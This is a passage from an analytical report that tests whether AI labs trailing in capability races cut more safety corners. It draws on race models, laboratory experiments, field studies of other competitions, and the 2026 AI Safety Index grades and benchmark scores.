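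These models support the distance claim only to the extent that labs' highest-variance bets are also their most dangerous ones, because "risk" in the models means variance, the spread of possible results, rather than recklessness. A lab that bets its budget on an untried design takes a high-variance risk, but it can still test the resulting model as thoroughly as any other. Skipping a month of safety testing makes a lab less safe, but the time it gains is fairly predictable. A bet can also be both high-variance and dangerous, for example if a lab lets AI agents run experiments without supervision in the hope of a breakthrough.

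Gambling can also push a laggard further back. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the laggard chooses a different research path from the leader's, even though it is less promising, because copying the leader would keep it behind. On average, this increases the leader's advantage. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower also chooses riskier paths, while the leader invests more. In both models, a correlation between trailing and gambling could arise partly because gamblers fall behind.

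### Unequal players in the 2026 models

The newest models add a danger that all players share, but not all of these models include a leader and a laggard. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

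This result compares crowded industries with less crowded ones, so it has little bearing on whether the trailing firm behaves worse. The one player the article treats differently is a public project that puts safety first, and it differs in its aims, not its position. The model is more useful on resources. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can improve safety, because they then have enough for both safety and speed. If that also holds for unequal firms, chip controls could make a lab less safe by leaving it short of computing power, even if being behind had no effect of its own.

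The players in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) differ instead in how much they value victory. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player, so anyone who is more restrained gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restraint, which depends only on the player who wants victory most. If falling behind made one lab more desperate to win, every lab would become more reckless, and a comparison between labs would show no effect.

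*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts with two equal firms, each deciding when to stop development permanently. The danger depends on the most advanced AI model and ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where more progress is no longer worthwhile for a firm level with its rival. With parameter values from one of the paper's examples, further development raises profits at a rate of 1.3 for a level firm and 0.54 for a firm one unit of progress ahead. A firm with a comfortable lead therefore has a reason to stop sooner, which is consistent with the neck-and-neck claim.

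*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the clearest treatment of unequal firms. In this model, two firms can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In another, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or pause to let safety research or the follower catch up.

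The follower races in both equilibria, but this adds no danger, because it is only developing capabilities the leader already has. The danger depends on how the leader responds. In one example, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader expects the follower to slow down once they are level, the leader slows down too. If it expects the follower to keep racing, its payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing, about 1.5 per cent more, so it races past the threshold.

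The assumption that followers add no danger would fail if a trailing lab released a model with weaker safeguards than the leader's, or with open weights. Such a model would create a danger that the leader hadn't created, even if it were less capable.

A small gap isn't always dangerous either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers labs that publish all their findings immediately. These labs are always level, yet they slow to the pace they would have agreed on, because no lab can gain a lead by hurrying. This fits Dafoe's description of competitive pressure. A close race is dangerous only if a little more speed could change who leads.

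### When cutting safety moves a player forward

Several of these models include reverse causation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that gives up 0.1 of safety gains 0.1 in its score. The two teams in the first example had capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, but both scored 0.4. A capability index ranks finished AI models, so it measures something closer to the score. An analyst who relied on it would see two labs that were level, one much more reckless than the other, and would learn nothing about how the capability gap produced their behaviour.

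The same thing happens in a race game by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces. A safe move takes a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Over the expected nine rounds, a player who is always unsafe covers 13.5 steps and one who is always safe covers 9, so the trailing player is usually the one who has been more careful.

Gan describes a scenario in which labs at full speed need 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. A lab that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, needs 22.1 months, which lowers its odds of winning the commercial prize. The figures are illustrative, but a four-month delay would be more than half the gap that ChinaTalk estimates between Chinese and American labs. In such a race, some labs would trail because they were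 cautious, so the correlation between trailing and recklessness would understate the effect of being behind.

### Possible shapes of the effect

The linear equation for recklessness represents the effect of being behind with a single coefficient, β, but the race models suggest that the effect could have several shapes.

| Shape | Assumptions that produce it | What happens if the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
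| Risk-taking peaks when labs are level | A small lead nearly settles the race, and labs know where they stand | Both labs become safer |
| A trailing lab takes more risks the further behind it is | Luck matters a lot, or the gambles open to laggards are also dangerous | The leader becomes safer and the trailing lab less safe |
| A trailing lab gives up | The lab can't leapfrog the leader | Its risk-taking ends |
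| All labs are equally reckless | Only the least careful lab determines the danger | Nothing, unless it makes one lab more desperate to win |

None of these shapes supports the lost-ground claim. In most of the models, a lab's choice depends on its current position, not its earlier ones, so a lab that has just slipped behaves like one that has always been in that position. The lost-ground claim needs another explanation, such as investors or managers who react more strongly to losses than to a stable position.

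The shapes can also combine. The leader may be fairly careful because it has a lead to protect, the closest pursuers may cut corners, and the labs at the back may have stopped trying. Recklessness then peaks a small gap behind the leader. Suppose five labs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 months behind, and their recklessness is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that position doesn't matter. But a lab that slipped from first place to two months behind would become three times as reckless, and one that slipped from two months behind to four would become two thirds less reckless. An analyst who saw only the first three labs would find a slope of 0.3 per month, and one who saw only the last three would find −0.3.

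## Experiments and evidence from other competitions

The race models leave open how people behave when they are behind. Experimenters have put volunteers into artificial races to find out, and economists have studied fund managers, weightlifters, biologists and airlines, who compete for much larger stakes. Only one of these experiments is about a race between safe and unsafe development.

### A race between Safe and Unsafe moves

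*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which strangers recruited online ran rival companies in two-player technological races. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move of 1 step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. An Unsafe move also paid 1.4 points more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the opponent did.

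At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser could not suffer a setback.

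The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected fewer Unsafe moves in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. But players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe moves.

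The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that players didn't behave as the model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group, so the groups differed in nationality as well as risk.

### What the players did when they were behind

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned before they saw the data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the log-odds of an Unsafe move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of that move. A negative coefficient on a player's lead means that players chose Unsafe more often when their lead was smaller or they were behind.

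The sign of that coefficient depends on what else is in the regression.

| Regression | Coefficient per step of lead | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Last moves of both players, no interactions | 0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| The same, with the player's first-round choice | 0.065 | above 0.1 |
| With interactions | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| With interactions and first-round choice | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| With interactions and a separate baseline for each pair | −0.286 | 0.064 |

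An interaction lets the effect of one factor depend on another. In the last three rows, the coefficient applies only to rounds that followed a Safe move by both players. The estimates in these rows are similar, but only one has a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is barely below. This is weak evidence for a result nobody had predicted, because researchers who try several regressions have several chances of getting a *p*-value that low.

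The interaction between a player's lead and the player's own last move is larger, at 0.466 (*p* = 0.011). It reverses the association for players who have just moved Unsafe, because −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170. The table below shows the results of adding up the published coefficients for each combination of last moves. The last column is for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the race were level.

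| Last round | Coefficient per step of lead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 0.170 | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | 0.205 | 45% |

Falling behind was therefore associated with more Unsafe moves among players whose last move was Safe, and with fewer among players whose last move was Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, so most decisions probably followed an Unsafe move. This explains why the coefficient is positive in the regressions without interactions, which average over all four situations.

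The opponent's last move was a much better predictor than the score. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players had moved Safe would have had a 65 per cent chance if the opponent had moved Unsafe instead. The coefficient is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) in the regression with interactions and first-round choice, and it is positive and significant in every version of that analysis. But copying a rival's corner-cutting is different from cutting corners because one is behind, because a leader can also copy a rival.

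### Why the experiment is not a clean test

In the experiment, the players' positions resulted from their own moves rather than from assignment. A player's lead is exactly half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe moves, so the player who is behind has always played Unsafe less often.

Suppose one player always has an 80 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe and the other a 40 per cent chance, and neither looks at the score. After five rounds, the first player is ahead by one step on average. An analyst comparing them would find the leader twice as reckless as the laggard, although position has no effect on either. The real data showed a similar pattern, with winners tending to play Unsafe more often than losers. This bias, which also appears in the model of cautious labs that fall behind, hides any tendency of laggards to take more risks.

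The first-round choice gives some idea of a player's habits, because nobody is ahead or behind yet. Adding it to the regressions moves the coefficient from 0.106 to 0.065 without interactions, and from −0.238 to −0.296 with them. Both coefficients fall, as one would expect if habits were hiding an effect of being behind. One choice is a crude measure of a habit, so a better measure might lower the coefficient further. This is probably the best argument for a real effect in the data.

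The same coefficient could also come from delayed retaliation. A player is behind only because the opponent has played Unsafe more often, and the regressions account for the opponent's move in the last round but not earlier ones. If players remember what an opponent did three rounds ago and retaliate, they will choose Unsafe more often when they are behind, even if they don't care about the score. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the causal effect of one round on the next. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would separate the two explanations, because the other player would be behind before the opponent had played Unsafe.

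The rules of the game also give a laggard a reason to play Unsafe that a real company may not have. Only a winner can suffer a setback, and *Racing to the Precipice* rests on a similar assumption. A player who is sure to lose therefore gains 1.4 points from each Unsafe move and risks nothing. For a player who is sure to win, one more Unsafe move in a ten-round game adds 6 percentage points to the risk in the 60 per cent group, which means an average loss of 6 to 7 points when about 110 are at stake. A sensible laggard would therefore keep playing Unsafe after a sensible leader had stopped, even if the laggard felt no pressure from being behind. An AI lab in fifth place, by contrast, can still lose customers or face a lawsuit after an accident.

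The researchers also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. There are four strategies in the simulation. Two copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe, one always plays Safe, and one always plays Unsafe. None of them depends on the score, yet the simulation reproduces the broad pattern of Unsafe moves across the three groups, so fear of falling behind isn't needed to produce that pattern. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only stable strategy in the simulated game is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind by choice for the whole race, which has a higher payoff than winning because the loser can't suffer a setback.

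### Experiments with a lead from the start

In a simpler kind of experiment, one player has a lead before anyone makes a choice, so the lead can't result from earlier risks. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) studied a two-person contest in which both players choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. The experiment varied the size of the lead and how strongly the results of the two players' gambles were correlated. In theory, both affect who gambles, and the laboratory subjects mostly behaved as predicted.

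To see why correlation matters, suppose a gamble changes a player's score by 0 on average, and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The laggard is 1 point behind.

- If only the laggard gambles, the laggard wins 16 per cent of the time.
- If both gamble and their results are independent, the laggard wins 24 per cent of the time, so the leader does better to play safe.
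- If both gamble and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the laggard wins about 1 per cent of the time, so the leader does better to gamble too.

If both players take gambles with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the gambles. When ρ is above 0.5, this is less than the standard deviation of 1 that results when only the laggard gambles, so the leader can protect the lead by copying the laggard. The laggard then prefers to do something different from the leader, as in Cabral's model, where the laggard picks a less promising research path.

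If gambling also raises the average result, the leader's best strategy depends on the size of the lead. Suppose gambling adds half a point on average, the two competitors' results are independent, and the laggard gambles. A leader who is 1 point ahead loses 31 per cent of the time by playing safe and 24 per cent by gambling. A leader who is 2 points ahead loses 6.7 per cent of the time by playing safe and 7.9 per cent by gambling. The leader therefore does better to gamble with the smaller lead and play safe with the larger one, while the laggard gambles in both cases. If leaders and laggards behaved differently only when the lead was large, it could be because secure leaders had become careful, not because laggards had become desperate.

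Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran two laboratory experiments in which players acting as firms invested in research to move their technology up a step. The researchers made competition fiercer by lowering what two firms earn when their technology is level. Fiercer competition made level firms invest significantly more in research and firms that were behind invest less.

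An example with invented profits shows why. Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns nothing, and each of two level firms earns 4 if competition is weak and 1 if it is fierce. A level firm that takes the lead gains 6 under weak competition and 9 under fierce competition. A laggard that catches up gains 4 under weak competition but only 1 under fierce competition. Fierce competition lowers the profits of level firms, so they try harder to get ahead, and laggards have less reason to catch up.

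These players had no safety to give up, so the result is about effort, not recklessness. If labs free up money and time for faster research partly by cutting testing, the result supports the neck-and-neck claim for labs that are level and suggests that a lab further behind may slow down. But although the experimenters controlled how fierce the competition was, whether a firm was level or behind later in the game depended partly on its own earlier investments, as in the race between Safe and Unsafe moves.

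Losing can also make people more cautious. Filippin and Gioia, in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, compared people who had lost a tournament with people who had received the same earnings at random, which separates the effect of losing from the effect of earning less. Men became significantly more risk-averse after losing. This is some evidence against the lost-ground claim that a recent setback makes a competitor take more risks. However, the participants could not win back the tournament through their later gambles, whereas a lab that has lost its place can still hope to recover it.

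Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, found that participants took more risk when a smaller share of them could win. An industry in which only the top one or two labs make money would therefore push every lab towards risk, including the leader. If trailing labs also competed in markets with fewer winners, an observer could easily mistake the effect of having fewer winners for an effect of being behind.

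Most of these experiments measure variance rather than recklessness. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) uses a definition closer to recklessness, covering actions that improve performance immediately but may lead to a large loss. It studies how such risk-taking depends on the intensity of competition. Releasing a model without finishing its safety tests fits that definition.

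### Fund managers and the sorting bias

The best-known field evidence that laggards take more risks comes from mutual funds. Investors tend to choose funds by their results over the calendar year, so a manager who is behind in June has six months to catch up. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. They compared how much each fund's returns fluctuated later in the year with how much they had fluctuated earlier. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility more than funds that were ahead. Comparing each fund with itself removes the effect of any lasting difference between bold and timid managers.

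Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, described a problem with this method that he called the *sorting bias*. Sorting funds by their returns in the first half of the year also sorts them by their risk in that half. When the market rises, for example, a fund with unusually high exposure to it does well and lands among the winners. In the second half, unusually high or low risk tends to move back towards normal. The winners then seem to have become more careful and the losers bolder, even if no manager reacted to the rankings.

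For example, suppose two funds both normally have a volatility of 10. In the first half of a year, one happens to have a volatility of 12 and the other 8. In the second half, both return to 10.

| Market in the first half | Mid-year winner | Apparent change in the winner's risk | Apparent change in the loser's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | The fund at 12 | −17% | +25% |
| Falls | The fund at 8 | +25% | −17% |

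A researcher comparing the same two funds would conclude that losing makes managers gamble if the market was rising, and the opposite if it was falling. This bias can also explain why studies of fund managers disagree. Losing managers may still gamble, but a change in volatility alone can't show that they do. Researchers need to measure the managers' decisions, such as which shares they bought and sold.

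The same mistake is possible whenever competitors' earlier risks affected their position. For example, a lab may fall behind because an unusually bold bet failed. If it then returns to its usual habits, a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if falling behind had made the lab more careful.

### Weightlifters and football teams

Weightlifting avoids part of this problem because lifters must announce the weight before attempting it. A heavier weight brings a better result if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. Lifters have three attempts at each of two lifts and can see where they stand between attempts. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, could therefore observe the risk professional lifters chose separately from their performance.

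They found that lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those in first place and those far down the ranking took smaller ones. Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, although they had the most to gain from a good lift.

This pattern resembles the example of the five imaginary labs, where recklessness peaked two months behind the leader. It fits neither the distance claim, under which the last lifter should take the most risk, nor a simple version of the neck-and-neck claim, under which the leader should take as much risk as the nearest rival. But the lifters' positions still depended on their own earlier choices. Someone who opens with a heavy weight and fails may be behind because of a preference for heavy weights, and may keep choosing them.

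In football, chance can influence which side is behind. In a two-game tie, each team plays once at home, where teams usually do better, so the team that hosts the first game is more likely to be ahead after it. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) used ties in which the order of the home games was random and therefore unrelated to the teams' ability. This is a natural experiment, which is missing for fund managers and weightlifters.

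Theory suggests that the trailing team should take more risks in the second game, when it has nothing to lose. The football results gave little or no support for this. Evidence from one sport isn't conclusive, and a team that lost the first game away knows it will have home advantage in the second, so it may not feel far behind. Still, the football study is one of the few field studies where the source of the lead is random.

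### Rushed work in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so the longer a team spends improving its work, the more it risks another team publishing first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used this field to study whether competition leads to worse science.

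Researchers deposit protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which attaches objective measures of quality to each one. Hill and Stein estimated how much scientific potential each project had before the work began. Projects with more potential attracted more competitors, and researchers finished them faster and with lower quality. The lower quality might instead reflect the difficulty of working with important proteins, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists who deposit structures in the same archive but whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Difficulty alone would have affected both groups, but the relationship between potential and low quality was weaker among these scientists.

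This outcome is much closer to recklessness than a fund's volatility or the weight on a lifter's bar, because a team that stops early gives up quality for speed. The same checks also apply to every team, whereas AI labs mostly report on their own testing. The result supports the neck-and-neck claim in a broad sense, because crowded races produced more rushed work, but it doesn't show that the trailing team in a race rushed more than the leading one. Teams often don't know how far their rivals have got, and each has reason to hurry if it might be overtaken.

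The comparison between the two kinds of scientist also shows that incentives matter. Both could work on equally popular proteins, but those with less to gain from being first cut fewer corners. A lab's position in a race may therefore have little effect on its behavior if its owners and employees don't depend on winning.

### Safety when money is short

Companies that are losing to their rivals often lose money too, and a shortage of money can reduce safety by itself. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller ones. An airline can save money by delaying maintenance or training less, and passengers can't easily see the difference.

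Two other things could produce the same correlation. A crash can frighten away passengers and reduce profits, and poor managers can make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe. Using profits from before the accidents helps rule out the effect of frightened passengers, but not that of poor managers, who may have been there for years.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) deals with this better. It uses several strategies, including looking at changes in cash flow, to separate the effect of money from other differences between companies. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after a loss of cash, and fell after a gain. Poor management can't easily explain why the same company becomes safer when it receives extra money. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so cutting safety was not simply a good way to save money.

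Neither study measured rank. The smallest airline in a country can be profitable, and the market leader can have too much debt. If a shortage of money makes companies careless, a trailing AI lab with a rich owner should be safer than a leading lab that is running out of cash. Under the distance claim, the leading lab should be safer. The two explanations also imply different remedies. If money is the problem, more funding could make a poor laggard safer without moving it closer to the leader.

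### What carries over to AI labs

These studies differ in why some competitors were behind or under pressure, and in who suffers when a risk goes badly.

| Competition | Source of the position or pressure | Behaviour or outcome measured | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and Unsafe moves (Fernández Domingos and Han) | The players' own earlier moves | Unsafe moves | The winner |
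| Contest with a lead (Nieken and Sliwka) | The design of the contest | Choice of a risky strategy | The player |
| Mutual funds | Returns earlier in the year | Volatility | The fund's investors |
| Weightlifting | Earlier lifts | Weight announced | The lifter |
| Football (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach) | Partly the random order of home games | Risk-taking in the second game | The team |
| Structural biology | Number of rivals | Quality of the finished structure | Scientists who use it |
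| Airlines | Low profits | Accidents and incidents | Passengers and crew |
| Workplaces | Debt and lost cash | Injuries | Employees |

A weightlifter who attempts too much loses the medal, whereas much of the harm from a badly tested AI model would fall on people outside the lab. The lab therefore has less reason to hold back, whether it is ahead or behind. In this respect, AI labs are more like airlines than athletes. But throughout the period Rose studied, federal safety rules limited how much a struggling airline could save on maintenance. Rose still found an association between low profits and accidents, and it might be stronger in an industry with fewer rules.

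The contests also have a known end. A fund manager has until December and a lifter has three attempts, so someone far behind near the end has no better option than a gamble. AI development has no fixed end. A lab that misses one release can try again with the next, and a failed gamble may cost it the money it needs to do so. A lab that will run out of funds in three months is more like the lifter before the last attempt, so desperate behaviour is more likely when a lab's survival is in doubt than when it is only a few index points behind.

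Volunteers who have two minutes for each decision and can win £2 also tell us little about how a company with a board, lawyers and investors would decide. Organizations can be more cautious than individuals because more people have to agree, or less cautious because nobody feels personally responsible. Fund managers and airlines are better evidence of how organizations decide, but they weren't randomly assigned to be ahead or behind.

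The structural biology finding is therefore the most likely to apply to AI labs. It concerns skilled teams that trade quality for speed over months of work, and their rewards for being first resemble those of AI labs. The evidence on debt and injuries is also fairly convincing because it comes from real companies and real harm. The evidence that being behind itself has an effect is much weaker. The studies that measured neglect of safety either didn't measure rank or, in the race between Safe and Unsafe moves, let the players' own choices determine it. The studies in which the lead was assigned or partly random measured gambling instead.

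## Comparing labs by safety grades and incidents

Studies of airlines and weightlifters can only suggest how AI labs might react to being behind. People who call trailing labs reckless usually point to the labs' own records, especially their grades in the AI Safety Index. The three leading labs get much better grades than the rest, but the grades provide little evidence that labs far behind are more reckless than labs just behind.

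### Who awards the grades

According to the Future of Life Institute, seven experts on AI safety and governance graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who helped write one of the race models discussed earlier. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. The experts graded the domains closest to their own work and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. At the beginning of December, this was still the latest edition listed on the institute's home page.

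| Lab | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
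| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The experts graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, so all nine companies could have received an A. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also says that its focus on documents may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, since they combine technical assessment with governance and transparency.

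### How closely the grades follow capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three highest safety scores of the nine labs. If they also had the three strongest models on 3 June, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 84 ways to choose three labs from nine, so this would happen by chance only once in 84 times.

This calculation depends on Google's position. In July, Artificial Analysis placed xAI, Meta and Z.ai within single digits of first place, so other labs may have been close to Google. If one of the trailing labs had a better model than Google on 3 June, only two of the three strongest labs would have had top-three grades. Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement 23 per cent of the time (19 of 84 cases).

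The same three labs led the previous edition in the same order, with scores of 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08, according to the Future of Life Institute. This makes a clerical error unlikely, but it isn't an independent test, because the institute graded mostly the same companies on mostly the same indicators, with a largely unchanged panel.

A rank correlation uses the whole order instead of only the top three. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual formula, Spearman's, is

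ρ = 1 − 6·Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of labs and *d* is the difference between a lab's two ranks. For nine labs, this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/120.

The table below shows what happens if the three leaders keep the same order in both rankings while the order of the six trailing labs varies.

| Capability order of the six trailing labs | Correlation for the six | Correlation for all nine |
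|---|---|---|
| Same as their safety order | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to it (average of all possible orders) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Exact reverse | −1 | 0.42 |

A correlation of about 0.7 across all nine labs could therefore arise even if capability and safety were unrelated among the six trailing labs. The overall correlation would be positive even if the trailing labs' safety ranking were the exact reverse of their capability ranking. Most of the correlation comes from a single difference between the three leaders and the six trailing labs, so the nine labs shouldn't be counted as nine pieces of evidence.

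The July positions allow a rough estimate of the correlation between capability and safety. If Meta, xAI and Z.ai had the strongest models of the six, ahead of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation for the six is between 0.26 and 0.94, depending on the order within each half, with an average of 0.60. For all nine labs, it is between 0.78 and 0.98, with an average of 0.88. If capability and safety were unrelated, six labs would still show a correlation of 0.60 or more about one time in eight.

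July is also a few weeks too late. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) listed xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 among the latest releases on 21 July, but the institute's experts judged earlier models from both companies. If xAI was further back in June, the correlation among the six would change, though not necessarily in a way that supports the distance claim. xAI ranks fourth of the six on safety, so ranking it first or last on capability would make the two rankings agree less than ranking it in the middle.

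The safety ranking of the trailing labs is unstable too. Five of them appeared in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, and the rank correlation between their two sets of scores is only 0.10, partly because Meta and xAI changed places. In the winter edition, just 0.19 points separated the best of these five from the worst. Including all eight companies that appeared in both editions raises the correlation to 0.79, again because of the three leaders. A ranking that changes this much in half a year is weak evidence about the effect of being four months behind rather than eight.

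If the distance claim is right, recklessness should increase from one trailing lab to the next. The grades drop between Google and Meta, but the order of the labs below that drop is not very reliable. A gradual decline could still exist, but the drop alone could just as easily come from something that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have in common besides their position.

### The order by domain

The gap between leading and trailing labs also appears in the grades for individual domains. Google, the weakest of the leaders, has a better grade than the best trailing lab in every domain, with one exception. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave both Google and xAI a C in information sharing. The grades in the six domains aren't independent evidence, though, because some experts graded several domains, and a good impression of a company in one may have influenced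 their grades in the next.

The ranking of the trailing labs depends on the domain. Meta has the best grade among them for safety frameworks, but for current harms it is behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and level with DeepSeek. xAI has the second-best framework grade of the six but an F for current harms.

The gap between leaders and trailing labs also varies by category. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, leaders average about 2 points more than trailing labs in risk assessment and information sharing, where the experts relied mostly on what companies have published. In current harms, where the experts also had outside benchmark results, the gap is 1.4 points. It is smaller still in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of future AI, but only because the trailing labs all received an F and couldn't score any lower.

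A company can't improve its benchmark results by writing a longer report, so they are worth looking at separately. The Future of Life Institute collected results from four benchmarks. HELM Safety tests, among other things, whether models resist jailbreaks and avoid social discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and fairness, and the Center for AI Safety's collection includes tests of lying under pressure and attacks on AI agents. There were no results for Meta.

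| Lab | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

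Google isn't in the top three on any of these benchmarks, and Mistral is last on all of them. Google's HELM Safety average of 0.87 appears to leave out a score of 0.00 on the discrimination test, which would lower the average to 0.70. Alibaba Cloud is first on HELM Safety and Z.ai is first on AIR-Bench. xAI, which has an F overall, is third on the Center for AI Safety's collection, where it did almost as well as Anthropic on dangerous virology questions but much worse on attacks against agents.

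The rank correlation between the overall safety score and each benchmark is still positive for these eight labs, ranging from 0.59 for AIR-Bench to 0.79 for the Center for AI Safety's collection. Some of this agreement arises because the experts saw the benchmark results before they graded. But Google ranks in the top three more because of its testing programme, framework and disclosures than because of how its model behaved. Those things matter, but a company of Google's size can also produce them more easily.

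### Tests that don't depend on the index

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model behaviour with 17 benchmarks, 12 developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also does private evaluations for AI labs and tests Nvidia's models, so it may have conflicts of interest. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, researchers keep the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

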